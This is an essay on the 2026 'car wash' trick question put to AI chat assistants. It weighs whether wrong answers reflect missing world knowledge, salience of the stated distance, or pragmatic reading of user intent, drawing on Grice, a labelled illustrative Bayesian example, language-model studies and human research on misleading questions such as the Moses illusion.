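# Trick Questions as Tests of Language-Model Understanding, and the Objection That They Measure the Reading of User Intent

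## The car wash question and the rival explanations of a wrong answer

The car wash question is a one-line test of AI chat assistants that spread across social media in February 2026. The user tells the assistant that he wants to wash his car and that the nearest car wash is 50 metres away, then asks, "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is "drive", because the car has to be at the car wash. Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that the Mastodon user @knowmadd put the question to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said "walk". The post then drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

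The car wash question is a trick question, one whose wording makes a wrong answer the most tempting. People have long asked each other such questions. They now also put them to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chat assistants, to find out how much the models understand, but they disagree about what a wrong answer proves. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* describes two camps on social media. Sceptics took the answer "walk" as confirmation that AI is not very intelligent. "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test," one wrote. Defenders blamed the person asking: "Stupid and unclear example." Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, made the defenders' complaint more precise. She thinks such challenges test how well a model works out user intent, meaning what a person wants from the answer rather than what the words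 literally say.

The four assistants were not unlucky. When Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question once to each model, 42 said "walk", mostly on the grounds that 50 metres is a short way and that walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. Danilevsky thought the question had stopped working by the time she spoke to IBM, since models had by then learned the answer from Reddit. That was true of some models at most. In a later poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 still chose "walk" and 12 "drive". (Opper, which is also Wunderlich's employer, sells access to models.)

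### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The pick is usually partly random, so one model can give different answers to the same question. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, starts from this process to explain the car wash answers. He says that a model that has not been trained on questions of this kind can easily continue one with a wrong answer.

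A language model trained only on text continues documents, and the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. To turn the model into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of good replies and on judgements of which replies are better. They call this stage post-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name, reports that work on better models increasingly focuses on this stage.

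The developers' stated aims for this stage go well beyond literal obedience, which bears on the dispute. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that helpfulness is not "naive instruction-following" and should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions". OpenAI (2025), in the rules it publishes for its own models, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". How often it should ask is a matter of taste. Some people on social media thought the assistants should have asked why the user was going to the car wash, but Hay replied that this "would get annoying really quickly".

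The system prompt, a text that the company or programmer offering the assistant places before the user's message, can change an answer even when the model and the question stay the same. Jo put a 100-metre version of the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times with no system prompt, and the model never recommended driving. It recommended driving all twenty times with a system prompt that gave it a role, told it to write out the situation and the task before answering, and supplied facts about the user and her car. But a longer system prompt does not always help. In a follow-up on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports 100 correct answers out of 100 when the system prompt contained only the instruction to write out the situation and the task. The same instruction produced 6 correct answers out of 20 inside one long system prompt of the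 kind commercial products use, and none inside another. A screenshot from a chat app therefore shows the combined effect of a model and a system prompt that the reader usually cannot see.

The other setting is the reasoning mode, which many products label "thinking". With it on, the model writes intermediate text, often at length, before the answer the user sees. Hay says that the models failing the car wash question are typically small or have this mode off. Wunderlich's repeated runs partly support this. xAI's Grok 4.1 answered "drive" in eight runs out of ten with reasoning and in none without it, but Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, also a reasoning model, never answered "drive".

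### What a wrong answer might be evidence about

Sceptics usually state their conclusion in terms of a world model, an internal representation of how things are and behave that a system can use to work out consequences. A system with a usable world model of this scene would represent the car as being where its owner left it, and could work out that an owner who walks to the car wash will arrive without it.

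The argument that silly mistakes reveal a missing world model is older than the car wash question. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about earlier GPT models, attributes it to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and summarizes it roughly as follows. GPT makes ridiculous mistakes that no human would make. Anything able to model the world would not make them. So GPT lacks that ability, and will still lack it even if more training data lets it answer every question on the list. The post disputes this argument's view of humans, saying that people have "complicated messy thought patterns" that come close to a world model when they are working well. If that is right, having a world model is a matter of degree, and one absurd answer is weak evidence of how much of one a system has.

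A second distinction, from linguistics, is between competence, which is what a system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A tired speaker can garble a sentence without having forgotten the grammar. Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "drive" in four of the runs. Its response in one of those included the reason that "the car needs to be at the car wash for this to happen". In another run, with identical wording, its response included the point that 50 metres takes less than a minute to walk. Since the models had to choose between two words, a few correct choices could be luck, but luck does not explain the correct reason. On that evidence, the model was able to connect the car with the car wash but often didn't, which is a failure of performance rather than competence.

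Another possible explanation is how the model takes the question. A face-value reading treats a question as sincere, well formed and asked for the reason it appears to be asked. Someone who asks a hotel receptionist whether to walk or drive to the station wants to know if the distance is comfortable on foot, and it would be unhelpful for the receptionist to treat the question as a riddle. Under this reading, the person asking the car wash question has a real option to walk, perhaps because the car is already there. The question does not say where the car is. User intent can differ even when the words are the same. A driver with a dirty car wants it clean, while someone collecting funny screenshots wants to see if the assistant will notice the catch.

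### Kinds of trick question

The right answer to the car wash question depends on an unstated requirement, that the car be present. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "hidden constraint" and contrasts it with a salient cue, a conspicuous detail that suggests an answer. Here the cue is the short distance. The paper points out that ordinary practical advice often has the same structure, as when the nearest pharmacy cannot fill the prescription.

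Other trick questions rest on a false premise, an assumption that is untrue or makes no sense. "Who is the king of France?" assumes that France has one. IBM's article also describes a more elaborate case from Phil Nguyen, who makes comic videos of his conversations with chatbots. He told several assistants that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how to drink from it. The cup is upside down, and the false premise is that the sealed end is the top. The assistants accepted this premise and replied that nobody could drink from the cup. ChatGPT even suggested that it was a "gag gift or novelty cup", which would make the description true. Accepting what a speaker assumes, instead of challenging it, is called accommodation.

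The remaining kind is a familiar puzzle with a changed detail. In the original version of one such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though most people's first thought is ten. If the bat simply costs a dollar, ten cents becomes correct, and anyone who recognises the puzzle and recites the original answer gets it wrong.

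The popular test of asking a model how many r's are in "strawberry" is a different kind of case. For a long time, models often answered two. The usual explanation is that a model receives text as tokens, each standing for a chunk of several letters, and has to have learned separately which letters a chunk contains. That explanation doesn't depend on what the asker meant or what the model knows about strawberries.

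### Three explanations

The simplest explanation of the answer "walk" is that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. It has learned from a great deal of text about walking, driving and car washes, but it does not represent the fact that washing a car requires the car, or at least not in a form it could apply to a new case. *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay on Marcus's newsletter, gives the sceptics' reason for preferring this explanation: developers can fix any one example, yet "examples keep rolling in because no robust solution has been found". Jo estimates that about 70 per cent of the wrong answers treated the question purely as one about distance and never considered what had to be at the destination. A model without the knowledge would give such answers, but so would a model that had the knowledge and did not use it.

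Another explanation, based on that possibility, is that the model has the knowledge but a cue overrides it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash? (2026)* calls this "salience bias": the explicit figure of 50 metres pulls the answer towards a comparison of distances, and the model overlooks the unstated requirement. If so, a different figure should change the answer. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a separate poll that put the car wash 8,500 metres away, 44 of 46 votes were for "drive". Two of Amazon's models justified their vote by the time and effort of so long a walk, the same reasoning about distance that yields "walk" at 50 metres. Jo's follow-up question also supports this explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had answered wrongly without a system prompt, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", and the model corrected itself in 95 per cent of cases. Jo concedes that this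 is a leading question. It nearly states the requirement, so the result shows that the model could use the fact once prompted, but not how readily it would have found the fact alone.

Defenders argue that the model read the question differently from how the tester meant it. It took a strange question at face value, as a cooperative listener would, and answered the nearest sensible question. On this account, the answer "walk" is evidence of how the model judges user intent, but reveals little about what it knows about cars. If this explanation is right, a model that says "walk" should switch to "drive" when told that the question is a riddle or that the car is at home.

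More than one explanation can contribute to a wrong answer, and their shares can differ from one question to another. A model may represent the requirement only weakly, so a strong cue overrides it more easily, and a short distance may make the question look like an ordinary request for advice. Ignorance probably doesn't explain why a current model accepts a king of France, since the same model will identify France as a republic if asked. With the altered bat and ball, the remembered answer can act as the cue, or the model may treat the missing "more" as a typo and answer the puzzle the user seems to have intended.

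Even a single reply can have more than one explanation. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash". The model may have lost track of where the car was, or it may have assumed that the car was already there, as a person might if they took the question to be sincere.

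## The objection from user intent, step by step

The suggestion that a model took the car to be at the car wash already has a serious theory behind it, though it can sound like an excuse invented afterwards. The philosopher Paul Grice presented the theory in lectures at Harvard in 1967. The published text, *Logic and Conversation* (1975), starts from the observation that people in a conversation usually share some purpose, if only a loose one, and expect each other's remarks to serve it. Grice's cooperative principle is that each speaker contributes what the "accepted purpose or direction of the talk exchange" requires at that moment.

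Grice divides the principle into maxims under four headings. The maxims of Quantity are to give as much information as the purpose requires and to give no more, though Grice has doubts about the second. The maxims of Quality are not to say what you believe to be false and not to say what you lack evidence for. Relation has one maxim, "Be relevant", and Manner covers clarity, brevity and order. Grice thinks people hold each other to similar standards when they work together without talking. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, and a cook who needs a spoon does not expect "a trick spoon made of rubber".

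Listeners use these expectations to work out things that the speaker never said, which Grice calls conversational implicatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of someone who asks "Could you close the door?" The hearer closes the door instead of answering "yes". In one of Grice's own examples, a driver standing beside a car that will not move says, "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut. The driver has no reason to suspect him of being unhelpful, so she concludes that, as far as he knows, the garage is open and sells petrol.

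Her conclusion depends on a pragmatic default, an assumption that a listener makes about a speaker unless there is reason not to. Here she assumes that the passer-by is trying to help. He could cancel the implicature by adding that the garage may be closed.

### From the maxims to "walk"

Grice's examples are mostly statements, but the same reasoning extends to questions. People normally ask a question because they want an answer they don't have. The argument applies to the car wash question as follows.

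1. The user asks whether to walk or drive, and nothing in the message suggests a joke or a test. The listener therefore takes him to want advice.
2. If his car were standing beside him, he would obviously have to drive it to the car wash. He would know that, so he would have no reason to ask.
3. People seldom ask questions without a reason, so the listener looks for a situation in which this one is worth asking.
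4. Several situations fit. He may have left the car at the car wash that morning, a relative may be bringing it, or he may only be going over to book a wash for tomorrow.
5. In all of them 50 metres is a short walk, and "walk" is good advice.

The listener does not have to decide which of these situations is the real one. Grice allows that several explanations may each make sense of a remark. The speaker then implies only that one or another of them holds, and the list of possible explanations may be open-ended.

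Grice's account also helps explain what is unusual about a trick question. When a teacher asks the class for the capital of France, the pupils know that she already knows the answer and is testing them. Friends swapping riddles have a similar understanding. But someone who types the car wash question into an assistant as if he wanted advice hides that it is a test. Grice writes that speakers who break a maxim "quietly and unostentatiously" are liable to mislead, so on this view the tester is partly to blame for the wrong answer.

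Step 2 is awkward for the argument, because the listener can find the question pointless only by recognising that the car has to come along. A model that arrived at "walk" by these five steps would therefore have known the hidden requirement and used it. A model could also take a much shorter route to "walk", matching "should I walk or drive?" to the many ordinary requests for advice about distance and answering without registering anything odd. Someone might describe both routes as taking the question at face value, but only the long one involves understanding the scene. The short one is very hard to tell apart from the explanation that the model overlooked the requirement because the distance was a conspicuous cue.

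### Danilevsky's version and the forum versions

Marina Danilevsky makes a weaker claim than this argument does. In her interview with IBM, she says that the ability to judge user intent comes mostly from experience and familiarity with the particular user. Her example is a doctor, who can tell what a patient wants even when the patient can't, whereas a search engine has only the symptoms the patient typed in. She doesn't claim that "walk" was a sensible answer to the car wash question. If that question tests how well models judge intent, they may have judged it badly. She doubts the point of the exercise, saying that anyone could devise a new question that gets an unwanted answer from a model, but "You can make a person do that."

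A commenter in *Culture War Roundup for the week of February 16, 2026*, a thread on the forum The Motte, distinguishes the general intelligence needed to find the right answer from the social intelligence needed to notice a trick question and answer it instead of the ordinary question it imitates. According to this commenter, models often answer such questions wrongly "while noting in their reasoning that the question is trivial as written", and then assume that the writer made a mistake. That would be an example of the long route. The commenter gives no transcripts or counts, so the remark is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as evidence of what usually happens.

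Others in the thread experienced the question differently. One pictured himself walking to the car wash, realised that he didn't have his car, and only then saw that it was a trick question. He used his world model to reach the answer before he recognised the tester's intent. Another asked how it was a trick question at all, since washing a car plainly requires having the car there.

The same thread shows how easily the appeal to alternative readings can be taken too far. The hung-over commenter used to ask models about a helicopter that leaves the Empire State Building and flies 300 miles north, 300 west, 300 south and 300 east. It lands in New Jersey, because 300 miles covers more degrees of longitude on the northern leg than on the southern one. Others raised magnetic north, map projections, the helicopter's range and the lack of a helipad. He replied that every puzzle depends on definitions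 and assumptions, and gave the example of asking which number stays the same when doubled. Most people say zero, but a "smart-ass in the back of the class" can say 12, "if we are using clock arithmetic".

Almost any question has an alternative reading, so finding one does little to excuse a wrong answer. The defenders must show that a reasonable listener would find the alternative reading more likely than the obvious one.

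### A worked example with invented numbers

Probability theory can make that claim precise. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach called Rational Speech Acts, in which the listener reasons backwards from the words to the situation most likely to have made a speaker choose them. Using Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies how common each situation is by how likely a person in that situation would be to say those words.

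The following numbers are purely illustrative. Imagine 100,000 people who want a car washed and are 50 metres from a car wash. For 95 per cent of them the car is close at hand, and for 5 per cent it is already at the car wash. People with the car close at hand hardly ever need advice, so suppose that only one in a thousand asks whether to walk or drive. Of those whose car is already there, suppose that one in twenty asks. Then 95 people ask with the car beside them and 250 ask with the car at the car wash. Written as a formula:

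P(already there, given the question) = (0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.72

Someone whose car is already there is 50 times as likely to ask the question as someone whose car is not. This makes a situation that was rare to begin with the more likely one, so "walk" is a reasonable answer. The ratio has to exceed 19, which is 0.95 divided by 0.05, for the unusual situation to become more likely than the usual one. Modest changes to the assumptions can bring it below that.

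| Assumption | Chance of asking, car with the speaker | Chance of asking, car already there | Chance that the car is already there, given the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| People ask obvious questions five times as often | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Only half of those whose car is there have a second vehicle | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.57 |
| Nine in ten of those whose car is there would mention it | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.21 |

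People do type questions without thinking them through, so obvious questions may not be as unlikely as the defenders assume. A more serious problem is that the unusual situation explains the question only if the user has another vehicle to drive. Someone whose only car is at the car wash can't drive there, and so has no more reason to ask "walk or drive?" than someone standing next to the car.

The objection in the last row of the table uses Grice's maxims against the defenders. *The Car Wash Test*, a Substack essay, draws from the maxims the rule that "if no extenuating circumstances are mentioned, assume the defaults". The defaults it lists are that the user is with the car, the car runs, and the user wants to get it washed at the nearby car wash. The maxim of Quantity supports this rule, because a cooperative speaker whose car was already at the car wash would see that the listener needed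 to know and would say so. *PragReST* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, with prompts that have the model compare what a speaker said with what the speaker could have said instead. The prompts also warn the model not to infer more than the context and the choice of words support.

If only half of these people have a second vehicle and nine in ten would mention where the car was, the chance that it is already there falls to about 12 per cent. If we instead add to the original group one person in a hundred who has no car to wash and is certain to ask the question as a test, the starting figure of 72 per cent drops to 18. "Drive" is then the better answer, because it is also the one the tester is looking for.

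The numbers are made up, but the direction of these corrections isn't arbitrary. The argument from Grice establishes that "walk" can be a reasonable answer, but not that an ideal listener would give it. An ideal listener is rather unlikely to do so, because the user doesn't mention where the car is.

### What the objection predicts

An actual model may not interpret a question as an ideal listener would. If models output "walk" because they infer a situation in which walking makes sense, there should be evidence of this in their behaviour.

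Their reasons should sometimes mention the situation they assumed, or at least remark that the question is odd. Jo found that some 70 per cent of wrong answers dealt only with distance, which counts against this, though not decisively. People rarely mention what they take for granted, and a model's stated reasons may not fully explain how it reached its answer.

If the objection is right, telling the model that the question is a brainteaser should also change its answer, because the model would no longer assume that the user sincerely wants advice. But a change would be hard to interpret, because the warning could also make the model look harder at the details, which would help just as much if the short distance had distracted it. A better comparison would include a version in which the user asks the model to think carefully and insists that the request is sincere. If the model switched to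 "drive" there too, the assumption of sincerity would not be what had kept it from that answer.

The objection's most direct prediction is that removing the ambiguity should eliminate the error. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a system prompt that gave the model the role of an expert adviser and included a short user profile saying that Sarah is at home and her 2022 Honda Civic is in the driveway. The profile helped a little. The model recommended driving in 6 of 20 runs, compared with none of 20 when it had the role but no profile. In the other 14 runs, the model had been told where the car was and still failed to recommend driving, so it is hard to argue that it assumed the car was somewhere else. However, it may have given the profile less weight because it was in the system prompt rather than in Sarah's own message.

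The model did far better with an instruction that supplied no facts about the car. When Jo told it to write out the situation and the task before answering, it recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17, and as getting the person there in the 3 failures. This fits Danilevsky's claim rather well, because spelling out what the user is trying to achieve is a large part of assessing intent. It doesn't support the view that "walk" was the answer of a cooperative listener. Jo tested one model on one question, with twenty runs per condition, so the experiment can't settle the matter for assistants in general, but it is the closest thing to a direct test of the prediction.

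The effect of distance, by contrast, does not help decide between the explanations. Li and colleagues found that models' answers follow the distance closely, but distance would matter just as much to someone whose car was already at the car wash and who had another car to drive.

### Whether misreading the asker is a failure of understanding

Even if a model misjudged what the asker wanted, sceptics can reply that this does not excuse its answer. People often send assistants questions they haven't thought through. A sincere user who has a dirty car at home and hasn't thought about the errand needs to hear "drive", and a good adviser would say so without wondering why anyone would ask. Wrongly answering "walk" also does more harm than wrongly answering "drive". A user whose car is already at the car wash can see that "drive, because the car has to be there" doesn't apply to him, whereas a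 user who hasn't thought about the errand and is told to walk arrives without his car. Both Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to serve what the user is trying to achieve, so "walk" is a failure by the developers' own standards.

Defenders can concede all of this and still deny that the failure reveals a missing world model, since the system may instead have misjudged why the user asked. A system that doesn't represent the need for the car should make the same mistake on ordinary requests. Asked to plan a Saturday with a haircut, a car wash and lunch, it might send the user round town on foot and still schedule the car wash. A system that just misjudges why people ask things should plan the day correctly and fail only on questions with a tempting second interpretation. Developers would also repair the two faults differently. I think the defenders are right that a bad answer alone doesn't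 tell us which fault produced it.

The separation has limits, because reading intent draws on knowledge of the world. Danilevsky's doctor understands what patients want largely because she knows medicine. Similarly, a listener needs to know what happens at a car wash to work out that the user wants the car there and not just himself. A model that knows little about car washes would misread the user for that reason. The defence that a model merely misread the intent is therefore convincing only where separate evidence shows that it had the relevant knowledge.

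### Guessing, asking back and covering both cases

A listener who is unsure what a speaker means can also ask. Danilevsky agrees with Hay that constant questions would annoy users, but adds that users also get angry when an assistant jumps to conclusions. Whether a question is worth the annoyance depends on how unsure the listener is and how bad a mistake would be.

Bila and colleagues built a game in which this trade-off can be calculated. A model receives instructions for stacking coloured blocks, some of which leave out a colour or a number. It earns 10 points for building the right structure and loses 10 for a wrong one. It may also ask one question per round, which loses it 5 points. Asking and then building correctly therefore earns 5 points. A guess that has probability p of being right earns 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, on average. The two are equal at p = 0.75, so the model should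 ask whenever it is less than 75 per cent sure.

The model plays with two speakers. Pia leaves a detail out only when the context supplies it, for example when the new stack should have the same colour as the last. Lisa leaves details out carelessly, and in 8 of her 12 incomplete instructions the natural guess is wrong. A builder that makes no other mistakes would score 80 points on the 24 incomplete instructions by always guessing and 120 by always asking. If it knew from the start which speaker to trust, it could score 180 by guessing with Pia and asking Lisa.

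None of the three models came close to that policy. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and built 73.1 per cent of all structures correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12 questions and built 85.6 per cent correctly, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked each about 9 and built 89.4 per cent correctly. In a separate version of the game, where the models rated their confidence after each round, GPT-5.1 and to a lesser degree Gemini gave clearly lower ratings with Lisa. Their ratings reflected her unreliability, but they did not use this information when deciding whether to ask questions. In the human comparison group, the people who asked questions asked Lisa more of them, even though nobody answered.

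With the same payoffs, asking is slightly better than answering for a listener who is 72 per cent sure that the car is already at the car wash. But the assistant can also give a conditional answer, which the block game doesn't allow. "Drive, unless the car is already there" covers both situations and spares the user a second message. Asking makes more sense when the possible readings call for long or incompatible answers, or when the assistant is about to do something it can't undo.

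### How well models infer what speakers mean

The objection assumes that models are fairly good at inferring what users leave unsaid, and in simple cases they are. With Pia, the three models filled in the missing detail as she intended between 89 and 98 per cent of the time, without any examples to learn from.

Language models do less well when the meaning depends on social detail. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) kept the wording of a question fixed and varied the setting. When a timid guest says "Don't you feel cold?" to a host sitting beside a draughty window, it is a request to close the window. Models chose among five possible meanings for each question. OpenAI's o3, the best of twelve models, chose the meaning most people had agreed on for 67 per cent of 400 difficult items, while individual people averaged 88 per cent. The gap overstates the models' weakness, because Arai and Ren picked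 these items partly for low agreement between models and people. On the full set, GPT-4o reached 82 per cent.

The kind of mistake is more relevant here than the score. The models tended to read too much into a question. When an older sibling confidently offered to carry some of the shopping for a younger one struggling with a heavy load, people took this as an offer of help, but a model interpreted it as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A model would make the same type of error if it imagined an unmentioned reason for the car to be at the car wash. However, Arai and Ren note that earlier tests mostly found the opposite bias, towards the literal meaning, so neither tendency is general enough to predict how a model will respond to a given trick question.

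*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tests how breaking Grice's maxims affects a listener. In its game, three "directors" each see one side of a toy-brick structure and tell a "builder" what to do, with language models in every role. Inaccurate instructions and irrelevant ones, such as changes to a wall already finished, led to more failed moves. Overlong instructions hurt an older builder, GPT-4.1-mini, more than the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Giving two instructions at once, which makes it unclear which one the director means, had almost no effect on either builder. The car wash question is more like the irrelevant instructions than the ambiguous ones, because the user offers a choice that his goal has already settled. The parallel is loose, but it suggests that ambiguity may be the smaller part of the difficulty.

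VanderHoeven and colleagues also told the builder either to take each message at face value or to consider how well it followed Grice's maxims. With GPT-4.1-mini in all roles and a tool for trying out moves, the second instruction raised average progress from 5.8 to 8.7 percentage points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When GPT-5.4-mini gave the directions, the second instruction made no reliable difference. The builder gains less from working out hidden meanings when the directions are already clear.

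A model may correctly infer what a user wants and still not use that inference in its answer. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either appreciation or criticism. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to distinguish the two wishes just before the model replied. The probe was almost perfectly accurate in all six open models, on phrasings that were not in its training data. When the sender only hinted at the wish, by calling the object a birthday present for their mother or a piece for their portfolio, the probe was still right 87 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for a classifier given only the words.

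Three of the six models nevertheless often gave unrequested feedback to people who wanted appreciation, holding it back only 57 to 65 per cent of the time. When Kwon strengthened a pattern of internal activity closely related to the one the probe had found, the figure rose to between 85 and 98 per cent. The models had contained the information about the sender's wish but had not acted on it. These were small models, and wanting praise for a birdhouse is very different from wanting a clean car. But if practical advice works similarly, a model could infer that the user wants his car washed and still answer the question about distance.

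## How people answer misleading questions

Defenders of the models often say that people would get the car wash question wrong too, which Wunderlich calls the most common objection to the test. Opper checked this by putting the question to 10,000 people through Rapidata, a company that gathers answers from large numbers of people online. They saw the same wording as the models and pressed one of two buttons, "drive" or "walk". "Drive" was chosen by 71.5 per cent, fewer than Wunderlich had expected.

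With so many respondents, sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. By comparison, the human baseline for SimpleBench, a set of trick questions for models, comes from nine people. The survey's format creates much larger uncertainties. Wunderlich reports no response times, no attention checks and nothing about who the respondents were. The models had to write reasons for their answers, but the respondents were not asked for any. A respondent who answers at random picks "walk" half the time. If a fifth of the respondents answered at random, about 23 per cent of the others chose "walk". If 57 per cent answered at random, all the others chose "drive".

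Nearly every adult knows that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there, yet about 2,850 people pressed "walk". A wrong answer can therefore come from someone with a good world model. But we can't tell from a button press whether that person imagined a car already at the car wash, reacted to the 50 metres or just wanted to finish.

Wunderlich also notes that GPT-5, which answered "drive" in seven runs out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human. But GPT-5's percentage is how often one system gives the right answer when asked repeatedly, while Rapidata's is the share of people who gave it when each was asked once. Rapidata's figure would be the same if 71.5 per cent of people always said "drive" and the rest never did.

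### Moses and the ark

Psychologists have studied a similar lapse since 1981, when Erickson and Mattson published an experiment with the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people say two, though most also know that the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts that the participants gave the inviting answer 52.3 per cent of the time, even though they had the relevant knowledge and had been told that some questions might be distorted. When the experimenters replaced Moses with Nixon, the effect disappeared.

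That average comes from only four questions, as Büttner (2002) notes in *Moses and the Ark*, a thesis that tabulates twenty years of such experiments. The rate also depends heavily on phrasing, so there is no single human error rate to compare a model with. In Brédart and Modolo's true-or-false task, French speakers accepted 9.2 per cent of the false statements that stressed the wrong name ("It was Moses who…") and 34.1 per cent of those that stressed something else.

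These people knew the story, so a missing concept can't explain the mistake. Another possible explanation is accommodation, in which the listener notices the wrong name, assumes the speaker meant Noah and answers that question. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) summarizes Reder and Kusbit's 1991 test of this explanation. They told some participants to take each question literally and say "can't say" if it was distorted, and others to ignore distortions and answer the gist. If people normally notice the error and choose to overlook it, reporting it should be the easier task. But the people answering the gist were faster and made fewer mistakes.

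When people missed a distortion, they had spent at least as long reading the distorted word as when they caught it, so they weren't simply skipping over the wrong name either. Studying the true facts beforehand made them quicker and better at answering, but no better at spotting distortions. Reder and Kusbit concluded that memory works by partial matching, in which a question retrieves a stored fact if enough of its terms overlap with that fact. Moses, another biblical figure, is similar enough to Noah for the match to succeed, but Nixon is not.

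Speckmann and Unkelbach also tested the charitable explanation, in four experiments with 914 people. Every question came with a fixed set of answers that included "can't say" or, in later versions, "This question can't be answered in this form," so participants could point out a mistake without being impolite. Students in the first experiment still chose the inviting answer to 49 per cent of the distorted questions, and an online sample in the second did so 53 per cent of the time. The average rate fell only from 54 to 52 per cent when the analysis left out questions for which a participant couldn't afterwards supply the underlying fact.

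Financial incentives made little difference. Students who stood to gain or lose 30 cents per question fell for an average of 7.8 of 20 distorted questions, compared with 8.9 for students with nothing at stake. The students with money at stake skipped more questions but did not reliably give more correct answers.

Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that the illusion does not come from people trying to be cooperative. Their results make it unlikely that people notice the error about Moses and tactfully ignore it, but are weaker evidence against the idea that trust in the speaker makes people check less carefully. Speckmann and Unkelbach suggest that a partial match may be enough in a cooperative setting, and they cite experiments in which the illusion was reduced by hard-to-read questions or a fishy smell, which people associate with suspicion. On this account, Grice's cooperative principle still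 contributes to the mistake, but the listener never notices anything odd. In the car wash question, this would mean answering "walk" without working out why the question was worth asking.

In experiments meant to make people more alert, Kamas and colleagues had 27 students study the relevant facts with a word in capitals. Students who had read "NOAH took two animals" later fell for 24 per cent of the distorted questions, compared with 33 per cent when the capitals had been on "TWO". But they also answered slightly fewer of the sound questions correctly, 90 per cent instead of 94.

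To separate detection from suspicion, Kamas and colleagues compared how often each student answered "can't say" to distorted questions and to sound ones. By this measure, the students' ability to tell the two apart had not reliably changed, but they seemed to have become more willing to call any question distorted. Some later manipulations did improve detection. In a further experiment that Büttner tabulates, the illusion rate was 42 per cent after an irrelevant preliminary question, but 30 per cent after a question about what distinguished the two names.

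The same caution applies to warning a language model about tricks. A warned model may catch more of them only because it flags more questions of every kind, including ones that contain no trick.

### Silly questions and the captain's age

The error in the Moses question is easy to miss, but psychologists have also asked children questions that are obviously odd, such as whether milk is bigger than water. Hughes and Grieve (1980) found in *On asking children bizarre questions* that five-year-olds were less likely than seven-year-olds to query them. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001) write in *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* that the study suggested children would try to answer nonsensical questions without asking for clarification or showing doubt. Answering the milk question doesn't necessarily mean that a child misunderstands the word "bigger".

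Later experiments made that conclusion doubtful. Waterman and colleagues (2000), in *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, gave children aged five to eight a mixture of sensible and nonsensical questions. Half of each kind were yes/no questions, and half were open. The children tried to answer three-quarters of the nonsensical yes/no questions but only a small proportion of the open ones. Three weeks later, the same children judged which questions were sensible and which were silly, and were nearly always right.

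Children who had answered nonsensical questions in an interview could recognise them as nonsense when asked to judge them. The judging task made it acceptable to call an adult's question silly, which the interview had not. An open question such as "What do feet have for breakfast?", an example Waterman (2024) recalls in *From the archive*, requires a child to invent an answer, whereas a yes/no question supplies two possible answers. A yes/no answer is also hard to interpret, because a child who says that a jumper is not angrier than a tree may have understood that neither has feelings.

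Adults also sometimes choose a ready-made answer when they can't know the right one. In *Interviewing children and adults*, Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001) told 128 children and 23 adults two short stories, then asked about details, half of which weren't in the stories. When a question about a missing detail began with a word such as "what" or "who", most people of all ages correctly said they didn't know. When it called for yes or no, most of the children and just over a fifth of the adults answered yes or no. The adult figure is rough because the sample was so small, but it is a reason for caution about Rapidata's test, which offered two buttons and no way to say that the question was odd.

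Around 1980, researchers at a mathematics teaching institute in Grenoble tested a misleading arithmetic question on 97 pupils aged about seven to nine. They told the pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of the pupils calculated an age from the numbers.

Many people took this as proof that school had taught children to do sums without thinking about what the numbers stood for. The idea of a "didactic contract", from the French mathematics education researcher Guy Brousseau, suggests a kinder interpretation. The contract is the set of mostly unspoken expectations that a teacher and pupils have of each other. Pupils who have only ever met solvable problems will expect this one to be solvable too, and will expect the solution to use the numbers they have been given. If so, 36 is their best guess at what the teacher wants.

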